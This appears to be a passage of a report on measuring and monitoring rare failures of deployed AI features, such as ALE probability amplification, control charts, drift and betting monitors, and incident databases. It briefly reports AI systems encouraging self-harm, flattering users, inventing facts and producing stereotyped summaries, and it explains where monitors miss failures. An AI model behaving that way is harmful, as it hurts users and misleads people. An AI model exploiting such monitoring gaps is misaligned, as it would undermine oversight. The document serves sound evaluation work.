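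### Failures too rare for any affordable sample

None of this helps much when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 acceptable artifacts for every true failure, and people would have to read about 300,000 artifacts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Yet a feature that publishes 10 million artifacts a day would produce 10,000 failures a day at 99.9% reliability and only 100 at 99.999%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that measuring such rates precisely by running the model repeatedly is prohibitively expensive.

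A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An evaluator with access to the model can also use these probabilities as evidence about outputs the model could have written but didn't.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz used these probabilities in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026) to measure failures that developers had deliberately made rare. In their main example, the model Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords or keys. The safe version takes the same time whatever the keys are. The failure is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can help an attacker guess the secret. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples)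 to write the safe version, after which 2,000 attempts would typically contain no failures.

### Amplify

The first step is to make the failure common by reversing the fine-tune. For each possible next token, software compares the probability from the original model with the probability from the fine-tuned one, and exaggerates the difference:

log p(α) = log p(original) + α × [log p(original) − log p(fine-tuned)] − a constant

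The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 go beyond the original, to a model that was never trained and that produces the failure more often than either.

Suppose a single token determines whether the code is safe. The original model picks the unsafe token 1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 0.1%.

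| α | Model | Chance of the unsafe token |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Fine-tuned | 0.1% |
| 0 | Original | 1% |
| 1 | Amplified | 9% |
| 2 | Amplified | 51% |

Each step multiplies the odds of the unsafe token by about 10. At first the failure rate also grows about tenfold with each step, but it levels off because it can't exceed 100%.

### Locate

The leveling off matters because ALE works backward from the amplified rate. It measures how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate is rising and assumes that the slope is the same all the way back to the fine-tuned model. In the table, the slope at α = 1 implies that each step back divides the rate by about 8. Two steps back from 9% give an estimate of 0.14%, close to the true 0.1%. At α = 2 the curve is flatter, and its slope implies that each step back divides the rate by only about 3. Three steps back from 51% give 1.7%, which is 17 times too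 high.

The evaluator therefore wants the highest α at which the curve is still straight. To find it, the software generates 128 outputs at each setting and calculates how far their probabilities have moved from those of the original model. This distance stops growing at about the point where nearly every output is a failure, so plotting it roughly shows the shape of the failure curve. The procedure requires no labels, whereas counting failures at many settings would use up the labels that ALE is supposed to save. In the password example, it selected α = 4.5.

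### Estimate

The evaluator now generates 1,024 new outputs at the selected setting and labels them all. In the example, 124 of them failed, or 12%. The slope comes from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that would count as failures, and software can calculate how much more likely each sampled failure would become if α rose slightly. The average of these changes, on a logarithmic scale, estimates the slope. The rate for any other setting is then:

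estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × steps back)

Reichherzer and colleagues use importance sampling to calculate a second estimate from the same failures. They weight each failure by its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the amplified model, which corrects for the difference in how likely the two models are to produce it. This estimate doesn't assume a straight line, but it can count only the kinds of failure that the amplified model produces.

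### How accurate ALE is

The researchers tested ALE on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly, in some cases by generating 100,000 outputs. Twenty-nine were for single expressions like the password check, and 12 were for complete functions from a benchmark of secure programming. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement in 37 cases, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. It estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labels per estimate, plus 1,700 to 2,900 unlabeled outputs for the scan in most cases. At that rate, 1,000 labeled ordinary outputs would usually contain no failures, and the rule of three would then give only an upper limit of 0.3%.

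ALE's worst estimates were for complete functions, with one about 8 times too low and another 5 times too high. Importance sampling did far worse on some of these functions, and one of its estimates was only about 1% of the true rate. The fine-tuned model failed in ways that the amplified model hardly ever did, so there were almost no relevant failures to reweight. When the amplified model did fail in the same ways, importance sampling was often more accurate than ALE.

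A factor of three is a wide margin but still useful. If ALE estimates that a feature fails 100 times a day, the true number is probably between about 33 and 300. That range could be enough to decide whether to launch the feature, but not to tell whether failures had risen by 20% since last month.

ALE might also make judge errors less serious. The researchers labeled outputs with fixed rules and tests, but a feature that writes captions would need a judge model. At an amplified failure rate of 12%, a false positive rate of 0.1% adds only about one wrong flag to 124 correct ones. Importance sampling loses this advantage because the real model usually writes acceptable outputs, so an acceptable output that is wrongly flagged gets a large weight. One such output among 1,024 would add roughly 0.1 percentage points to the estimate and hide a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

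Two earlier methods are similar. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) also mixes a model with a less safe version, but labels outputs at several settings and fits a line through the results. When Reichherzer and colleagues compared this method with ALE using equal numbers of labels, the typical error was a factor of 2.1 for the fitted line and 1.35 for ALE. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates unsafe versions of a model by changing its internal activations, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement and can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It has also estimated how often models flatter users or make things up, which is closer to what goes wrong in summaries.

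### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can mean that every article has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a bad poll, or that one article in 100,000 gets a bad poll every time. The researchers tested ALE on fixed prompts, where only the model's random choice of tokens varies. For most small features, the input varies far more, because the same template handles a different article or video each time. The poll about Lilie James probably came from a rare input, and the model would quite likely have written something similar if asked again for a poll on that article.

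In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) removed the random choice by having their models always write the most probable token. They asked how often a random input would lead to one particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and then used each method to estimate those rates from about 65,500 runs. Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that trigger the token and correcting for the search, generally did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations. But the models were tiny, with four layers at most, and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens rather than natural text such as news articles.

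Importance sampling has a serious weakness in that it returns an estimate of zero when its search finds nothing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happened with the rarest tokens, while the best activation method tended to overestimate. They propose splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as six successive 1 in 10 chances make a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the activation method could do better because it erred on the high side. A company deciding whether to release a feature may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

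Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, come closer to the problem of a caption or poll feature. They estimate each input's own chance of producing a failure, then study the inputs with the highest chances. As the number of inputs grows, the highest chance rises in a regular way, so a small test can forecast a much larger release. Suppose that a company tests 1,000 articles and finds that the riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 0.01% chance of a bad poll, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least a 0.1% chance. The negative logarithm of the chance has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast assumes that it will fall by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in articles:

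| Riskiest share of articles | Negative logarithm | Chance of a bad poll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The actual method fits a line through the ten riskiest inputs. Jones and colleagues tested it on, among other things, requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method is less precise than ALE, but it covers inputs that nobody has tried yet.

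The forecast assumes that future inputs resemble the test set, and it depends heavily on the ten riskiest inputs in that set. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the forecast is normally too high but can be too low if the test set lacks a rare type of input that often leads to failure. A news site runs this risk if none of its 1,000 test articles reports an unexplained death, because the other articles give little warning of what the model will write beside one that does.

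### What these methods require

ALE requires the full list of token probabilities from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Developers that train their own models have these, as does anyone working with two downloadable versions of the same model, but a retailer that sends prompts to another company's model usually doesn't. Many small features also rely on a prompt alone, so there is no fine-tune to reverse. The evidence for ALE comes from one model writing short pieces of code, so ALE may work less well on captions or summaries, which can fail in many more ways. The method of Jones and colleagues requires less access to the model, because an evaluator can estimate each input's chance of failure by generating many outputs from it. In their experiments, this took 100 to 500 outputs per input.

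All of these methods also need a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether an output has failed, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that rule. For two of the 41 rates in the ALE tests, every failure in the direct count was a program that used the safe method of reading a file but didn't handle the resulting error properly. The benchmark counted these as security failures, although they didn't show that the code was unsafe.

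## Detecting failures that no one defined in advance

Anomaly detection needs no written definition of failure. Software compares a feature's current outputs with those from a reference period and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed models need this kind of monitoring, which detects changes in a system's behavior but does not judge whether an answer is good.

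The result depends on the reference period. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) allows a comparison with either the previous period or a fixed baseline. Suppose a feature's summaries get 1% longer every week. A comparison with the previous week will probably never raise an alarm, even though the summaries are 30% longer after six months than at launch. A fixed baseline would reveal this growth, but a baseline from July would also raise alarms about Christmas articles. A company can run both comparisons at little extra cost.

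### Control charts on simple counts

The oldest method is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced at an AT&T production facility in 1924, according to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025). Staff plot one quantity over time against its average and investigate any point outside set limits. IEEE's *Control charts* places those limits three standard deviations above and below the average.

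For a feature that writes captions or polls, a team could monitor the average length, the share of requests the model refuses, the share of outputs a filter blocks, or the number of complaints. These don't measure quality, but they are easy to track and often change when something breaks. A chart of how many captions repeat a sentence from another caption might well have exposed TikTok's captions about hammers and rubber chickens.

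For a share p of n artifacts, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives these limits:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model normally refuses 2% of requests and staff count refusals among 1,000 requests a day, the three-sigma control limits are 0.7% and 3.3%. If they count refusals among all 10 million daily requests, the limits are 1.987% and 2.013%, and small changes in the mix of news would push the rate outside them on most days. These limits allow only for random variation between samples, so a feature with this many requests needs limits based on how much the rate actually varies from day to day.

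If this daily variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the limits are 1.4% and 2.6%. According to Analyse-it, a chart like this gives a false alarm about once every 370 points. A team with 50 independent charts would therefore get one about every eight days.

Small, lasting changes take a long time to show up. If the refusal rate rises to 2.2%, each day's point has only a 2.28% chance of falling outside the limits. Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* gives the average wait as 1 divided by that chance:

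1 ÷ 0.0228 ≈ 44 days

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) credits it to a 1954 paper by Page. Each day, software subtracts 2.1% from the refusal rate and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total turns negative. At the normal rate of 2%, the total keeps falling back to zero. At 2.2%, it gains 0.1 percentage points a day on average, so it reaches an alarm level of 0.95 points in about 10 days. This alarm level produces about as few false alarms as the ordinary chart.

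### Distances between collections of text

Counts can stay the same while the content changes. To detect this, software can turn each artifact into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measures the distance between today's embeddings and those from the reference period. If video captions turned into advertisements of the same length, the distance would grow even though the length chart stayed flat.

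A distance between whole collections changes little when only a small part of them changes. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in moderating abusive comments. Its general measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. The paper applies this measure to short strings of characters, but a simpler case shows the problem. If comments are either ordinary or abusive, and the abusive share doubles from 2% to 4%, the distance is only about 0.05.

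Xin and colleagues therefore added narrower monitors, for example for attacks on identity groups and for the moderation model's uncertainty. They report that these detected risks the general distance missed. One monitor counts abusive comments that the model failed to catch, which requires correct labels that a live feature seldom has. Someone also had to decide in advance to watch for attacks on identity groups, so this approach loses part of the advantage of not having to define failures beforehand.

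Common detectors also differ in how often they raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of income data in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which is popular in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when it had 200. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever gave a false alarm, but it also missed nearly every real change, even when people's recorded ages shifted by 20 years. Singh used its default settings and changed only one of 14 columns, so better settings might help. The test didn't involve text, but a company whose embedding monitor rarely raises an alarm should still plant some bad outputs to check that it catches them.

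### Clusters that a person can name

Clustering helps with dilution because it measures change in one group of outputs at a time. Software groups outputs with similar embeddings and compares each group's share of the total with its share in the reference period. A person then reads a few examples from any group that is new or growing fast, and decides what they have in common and whether it matters. A person who saw 50 rubber-chicken captions together would recognize the problem at once, even though nobody at TikTok would have thought to write a rule about rubber chickens.

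Grouping works only if the failures resemble one another and are numerous enough to form a group, which rules out most tail failures. It also treats everything in a group as equivalent, an assumption that *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* acknowledges. For example, a poll about why a woman died could end up in the same group as one about why a team lost.

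### Monitoring by betting

Most of these methods require staff to choose what to measure before they know what will change. A narrow measure may miss the change, while a broad one may respond slowly. If staff keep revising the measure as outputs come in, ordinary statistical tests lose their protection against false alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) solves this with the kind of imaginary stake that an auditor can use to stop early.

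Staff first set aside a reference set of outputs produced before any change. New outputs then arrive one at a time, and before each one the program bets on what has changed. It uses the earlier outputs to estimate when a change might have begun, then builds a score that is high for outputs after that point and low for those before it. For restaurant reviews, the score might be 1 if a review mentions the atmosphere and 0 if it doesn't.

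The next review decides the bet:

return = score of the new review − average score in the reference set

new stake = (1 + old stake) × (1 + 0.5 × return)

The stake starts at 0, and the program adds one unit before every bet. Without those additions, losses during a long quiet period could use up the stake before the change came. The factor of 0.5 limits each bet so that one bad guess can't lose the whole stake.

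Suppose that 52% of the reference reviews mention the atmosphere. A new review that mentions it has a return of 0.48 and multiplies the stake by 1.24. One that doesn't has a return of −0.52 and multiplies it by 0.74. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair:

(52% × 1.24) + (48% × 0.74) = 1

If mentions have risen to 88%, the stake grows by an average of 18% per review:

(88% × 1.24) + (12% × 0.74) = 1.18

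The alarm goes off when the stake reaches a threshold, say 1,000. As long as nothing has changed, every bet is fair whatever the program guesses, so on average the stake can't exceed the number of units added. A false alarm therefore takes at least 1,000 reviews on average. This guarantee holds only if the program fixes each score before it receives the next review and chooses that score without using the reference set.

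The guarantee is approximate because the reference set only estimates the true average. The estimate improves as the set grows, and Zhou and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough in their tests. A feature that must run for months between false alarms should probably use more, because an error in the average biases every bet on the same question in the same direction.

The threshold sets the minimum average number of outputs between false alarms, so the number of false alarms per day depends on how many outputs the program bets on. A program that bet on all 10 million of a day's outputs with a threshold of 1,000 could raise thousands of false alarms daily. If it instead bet on a random 1,000 a day with a threshold of 30,000, false alarms would be at least 30 days apart on average. The higher threshold delays detection only a little. In the restaurant example, once the program has found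 the right question, the stake typically reaches 1,000 after about 30 reviews and 30,000 after about 55.

### What the betting experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the bet. One works directly on embeddings. In another, a language model lists key phrases from each output, and software clusters the phrases and finds the clusters that changed most. The language model then turns those clusters into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" A combined monitor averages the stakes from the two methods.

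| Data | Change | Fastest monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Combined |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Combined |
| Clinical notes | An update to the AI that drafts them | Combined and embeddings |

These monitors generally detected the changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. On the restaurant reviews, they even beat a fixed monitor that the researchers had aimed at ambiance, because it is hard to choose words whose embeddings point in the direction of a change.

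The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes and doctors edit them. The researchers used drafts and edits from the 60 days before and after a known update. Answers to the questions showed that doctors had less need to restructure the notes or remove redundant content after the update. Many of the rheumatologists said the notes had improved, so the monitors' alarm was correct, even though the change was for the better.

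This is good evidence that the method detects broad changes and can help explain them. But the researchers knew when each change happened. The changes they created in the reviews and photographs also affected at least 36% of the outputs, while a rare failure might affect 0.001%.

### Ninety failures among 100,000 flags

To catch failures that rare, a detector has to flag individual artifacts, and almost all of its flags will be wrong. Take a feature that publishes 10 million artifacts a day, 100 of them true failures, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

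100 failures × 90% = 90 rightly flagged

9,999,900 acceptable artifacts × 1% = 99,999 wrongly flagged

alert precision = 90 ÷ 100,089 ≈ 0.09%

Alert precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 1 in 1,100 here. Checking a day's flags at 20 seconds each would take 556 hours, or about 70 people working eight-hour shifts. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000.

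These flags are still useful, because a person who reads flagged outputs finds a failure about 90 times as often as one who reads at random. The detector could therefore supply the risk score for a weighted sample. If it also ranks its flags well, staff could read the day's 500 strangest outputs in under three hours. But if staff treat every flag as an alarm, they will soon ignore all of them.

The total number of flags is no better as a warning. If an update tripled the failures to 300, the expected total would rise by only 178, but the daily total already varies by about 300 in either direction by chance.

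### Why a tasteless poll looks normal

Assuming even 90% recall is optimistic for some failures. The poll about Lilie James read like any other poll, and the article beside it was ordinary crime news. The problem was pairing the two, so a detector has to score the source and the output together.

Xie proposes something similar, scoring the prompt, the response and any later feedback as one unit. A news site could have a language model answer questions about each article and its poll, such as whether the article reports a death and whether the poll asks readers to guess a cause. Software would then look for unusual combinations of answers.

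The reference set is crucial here. If the site has always attached a poll to every article, its own history is full of guessing games about deaths, and the combination will look normal. Editors could instead approve 1,000 pairs that they would be happy to publish. Suppose that 2% of the articles in that set report deaths and 30% of the polls ask for a guess. If the two were unrelated, about six pairs would combine them:

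1,000 × 2% × 30% = 6

If the editors approved none, the gap is unlikely to be chance, and software could flag the combination even if no one had written a rule about deaths. However, 50 questions make 1,225 possible pairs, and some gaps will be accidental. A person would have to decide whether each gap made sense.

Good evidence supports joint scoring only where the mismatch between output and source is simple. In automatic captioning, any text is suspicious if a detector finds no speech in the recording, and researchers have measured how well this check works. The study of clinical notes examined drafts together with doctors' edits, so it supports using feedback but didn't test comparing the drafts with their source.

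There is less evidence on matters of taste, and it is less encouraging. *DART* (2026) compared a judge model with two people on 200 cases, asking whether a model's explanations had become more harmful after further training. The judge caught 80% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. Most of the cases it missed were implicit, such as explanations that discussed an offensive premise in a matter-of-fact tone, as the poll did. At a 15% false positive rate, the judge would also flag about 1.5 million acceptable artifacts a day.

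### Proxies that show change but not harm

Published accounts of monitoring rarely establish whether a detected change hurt anyone. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources in November 2026, 37 of them academic and most of the others websites of monitoring tools. It found that the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late or never, so monitoring relies on proxies such as distances between distributions, response times and scores from judge models. These proxies are better at detecting a change than at showing whether it did harm.

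A proxy can signal a problem where there is none or miss a real one. The new clinical notes, for example, differed from the old ones but were better. AI-written headlines could become less accurate while their average length, vocabulary and filter rate stayed the same. Naveed and colleagues recommend having people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases, because reviewing only the flagged cases can't reveal what the monitor missed.

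The evidence that monitoring tools work is also weak. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 33 were tool websites. One vendor says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but that doesn't show how well the product detects failures.

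Comparing embeddings was among the less common techniques in the review, and most work on drift concerned structured data rather than text. Only one source covered models that run on users' own devices, as Apple's summaries seem to. Companies may have better internal monitors that they don't write about, so the review can't show how well the best teams monitor their systems.

Of the 94 sources, 31 mentioned the difficulty of finding the cause of a problem, making it the most frequently mentioned challenge. Few tools helped with it. Fifteen sources mentioned badly chosen alert thresholds, which can produce so many alarms that engineers stop paying attention.

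### Sudden breaks and steady failures

Anomaly detection is most useful when a model or prompt update breaks something that used to work. Such updates can come from outside the company. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired. In that week, a feature that publishes 10 million artifacts a day would have published 70 million. A chart of output lengths costs almost nothing and might have caught the change within a day.

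An alarm on live outputs may mean only that the news has changed. To check whether the feature itself has changed, a company can save a few hundred articles and run them through it every day. Because the articles stay the same, any larger-than-usual difference in the outputs must come from the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. Staff can then return to the previous version or switch the feature off while they investigate.

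A low failure rate that has been steady since launch produces no such break. Suppose that a company could somehow count every one of a feature's tail failures, and that they average 100 a day. If they occur independently, the standard deviation is about 10, so the control limits are 70 and 130:

100 ± 3 × √100 = 100 ± 30

The count would stay inside those limits nearly every day, and the chart would show a process "in control". In Shewhart's terms, variation within the limits is common-cause variation, which IEEE describes as inherent and stable. A process that is in control is predictable, but its results may still be unacceptable.

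The Microsoft poll may well have been a failure of this kind. If the software had attached polls to articles about deaths since its first day, every reference period would have contained similar polls, and a monitor that compared October's polls with September's would have found no difference.

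## What users, journalists and outside auditors catch

Readers objected to the poll about Lilie James without needing a reference period, because they had the article in front of them and could see that the poll was in terrible taste.

Readers also greatly outnumber reviewers. Suppose that a tasteless poll gets 1,000 views and that one viewer in 1,000 complains:

chance of at least one complaint = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

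A reviewer who reads a random 1,000 of the day's 10 million artifacts has a 0.01% chance of picking that poll. The company is far more likely to learn about it from people outside it, provided someone at the company reads the complaints.

### What users report

People report errors that are offensive and share ones that are funny, so ordinary mistakes get less attention. Users shared screenshots of TikTok describing a dancer as a collection of blueberries, but they probably wouldn't have shared a description that named the wrong dance.

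Believable errors produce very few complaints, because most readers don't recognize them. Suppose that only one viewer in a million spots a false summary and reports it, and that in one day a feature publishes 10 tasteless polls and 10,000 false summaries, each with 1,000 views:

10 polls × 1,000 views × 1 in 1,000 = 10 complaints

10,000 summaries × 1,000 views × 1 in 1,000,000 = 10 complaints

Staff who went by complaints would think the two problems equally common.

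User reports correlate only weakly with prevalence at Pinterest. Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go unreported, that some users don't report content they went looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to analyze. Careless or malicious reporting is probably not the main reason, because the comparison used only confirmed reports. Hardly anyone goes looking for a bad caption, so under-reporting is probably the bigger problem for generated text.

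Journalists look for stories, so they favor failures that are surprising or controversial. They are also unusually good at catching errors in AI news features, because they know what the original said. The BBC, 9to5Google and PC Gamer all found false or misleading versions of their own headlines. Nobody has a comparable reason to check a summary of blender reviews. Published examples therefore lean heavily toward news, but that doesn't mean news features fail more often.

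### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect such cases, mostly from the press. *Incident 612* in the AI Incident Database covers the Microsoft poll. It has a short description and lists the company that allegedly built and ran the system, the parties harmed (the Guardian and James's family), a risk category and 17 press reports. Its date is when the story reached the press, not when readers began to complain. The entry doesn't include how many polls Microsoft had published or how many people saw this one, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

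Another hundred polls about deaths wouldn't have raised the count either, because the database groups similar cases with the same cause, harm and system under the first reported incident. The entries also record publicly documented allegations without establishing whether every claim is true, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026).

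The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that works differently. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compare the two:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles that people submit | Clusters of articles from a news platform |
| Filter | Human editors | Language models |
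| Total in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD's total for incidents alone is more than six times the other database's, even though the two probably draw on many of the same news stories.

Part of the gap comes from duplicates. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software is likely to file an article as a separate event if it appears more than four days after the original. But one entry can also cover many failures. For example, the OECD lists *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* as a single incident. The entry's AI-generated summary puts errors at "about 9-15% of search results", but Oumi tested overviews for benchmark questions, not search results in general.

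The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of volunteers. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. The number of press reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of public interest because one prolific contributor often submits many of them (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025).

### Why the counts are not failure rates

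Mengesha and colleagues list six stages a failure has to pass through before it becomes an entry in the database: someone detects the harm, recognizes it as an AI failure, records it and reports it, and then the database picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. A failure with a 90% chance of passing each stage has a 53% chance of reaching the database, and one with a 10% chance at each stage has a one in a million chance. Shocking chatbot outputs that spread online are among the most likely to get through, and slow, diffuse harms are among the least likely.

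Incident databases also miss some harms because of how they define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up without one rarely appear in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzed 1,331 incidents involving children, also warns that subtle persuasion and growing dependence are probably undercounted.

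A rising count can even accompany a falling failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
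| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries grew sixfold and the number of harmful conversations grew about 1.7 times, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because they assume OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT apply to other chatbots. Still, the database held a handful of entries for what were probably millions of events.

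Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, found that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies because the databases rely on media coverage. A famous company with a careful process could easily have more entries than an obscure company without one.

The databases are still useful as a record of how features fail, and their entries can supply test cases. The true number of failures is usually at least the number recorded, so an empty search result is not evidence that a feature is safe.

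### A bias that no single summary reveals

Some failures never reach a database because no individual output is wrong. If an article mentions that a man is Hispanic, a summary that repeats it is accurate, and so is a summary that leaves out that another man is white. The bias appears only if summaries repeat one ethnicity much more often than the other.

AI Forensics tested Apple's on-device model for this in a study published in February 2026. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the design. The researchers reached the model through the framework that Apple offers to app developers. They wrote 200 fictitious news stories, made four versions of each that differed in the protagonist's ethnicity, and had the model summarize every version ten times:

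200 stories × 4 versions × 10 runs = 8,000 summaries

| Protagonist | Summaries that mention ethnicity |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

This is a strong design, because the versions of a story differ in nothing else that could explain the gap. Ten summaries of one story may be nearly identical, so it is safer to treat the data as 200 observations per group than as 2,000. Even then, the gap between white and Hispanic protagonists is 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±8. The gap between white and Black protagonists is 11 points, ±10, so the evidence for it is weaker. (Both intervals ignore the matching of stories across groups, which would probably narrow them.)

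An ordinary user would be very unlikely to notice the smaller gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, someone would need about 310 summaries about white people and 310 about Black people, each with its original. A complaint button or a news story is unlikely to produce that comparison.

The researchers also used 200 real BBC headlines to test how the model treats names. Summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%, and more often referred to men by surname alone, a style that research links to higher perceived status. This result is less certain because real headlines about men and women differ in other ways and the sample is small. If half the 200 headlines were about women, the interval for the 11-point gap would be about ±12 points, which includes zero.

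Another test used more than 70,000 short texts about two people in different professions, with a pronoun that could refer to either. The model assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. Random choices would have followed the stereotypes about half the time.

Finally, 900 texts left it unclear which of two people a statement applied to, and the people differed in something like religion, disability or sexual orientation. One text mentioned two clients, one of whom had tested positive, and the summary gave the result to the gay client. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model with a third as many parameters, took the same test:

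| | Apple's model | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented associations | 15% | 6% |
| Share of those that fit a stereotype | 72% | 59% |
| Stereotyped inventions among all texts | 11% | 4% |

The difference between 15% and 6% is too large to be due to chance, so a small model doesn't have to invent this often. The difference between 72% and 59% is less certain because Gemma invented only about 54 associations. A model can also invent less by shortening less, so a full comparison would have to check that the summaries were equally brief.

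The size of each test matters more than the study's total number of summaries, which is unclear. Journalists reported more than 10,000 summaries, but AI Forensics' own project page lists 70,000 texts for the pronoun test alone. The lower figure may leave out that test. If the researchers also summarized each BBC headline ten times, the other tests add up to 8,000 + 2,000 + 900 = 10,900 summaries.

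### Constructed texts and ordinary messages

AI Forensics acknowledges that its texts are "synthetic constructions", not natural notifications, and that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider considers this the study's biggest flaw. It is a serious objection to treating 77% as a failure rate for iPhones, because the figure applies only to texts that are ambiguous in this way. Suppose that one notification in 1,000 is:

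0.1% × 77% × 67% ≈ 0.05% of summaries with a stereotyped guess

At 100 million summaries a day, that would be about 52,000. Nobody outside Apple knows the real share of ambiguous messages, and Apple may not know it either.

Some of those guesses would also be right, because "she" in a real message refers to a particular person, and the nurse is often a woman. The errors would mainly affect people who don't fit the stereotype, such as a female surgeon whose words the summary attributes to a nurse.

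The objection has little force against the ethnicity test, because its stories state the protagonist's ethnicity outright. Those stories are artificial in another way, since real articles seldom mention that someone is white. But the test was meant to show whether the model treats the same fact differently for different groups, not how often ethnicity appears on people's phones. Constructed pairs are the best way to detect such differences.

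The researchers may not have tested what users get. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) examined the version that came with macOS 27. Apps that use the public framework get the base model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes a model for a particular use. Simon assumes that Apple tunes each of its own features with a separate adapter. If the same was true of the earlier model, Apple's notification summaries may be more or less biased than the ones AI Forensics collected. AI Forensics' results apply more directly to other companies' apps that use the framework.

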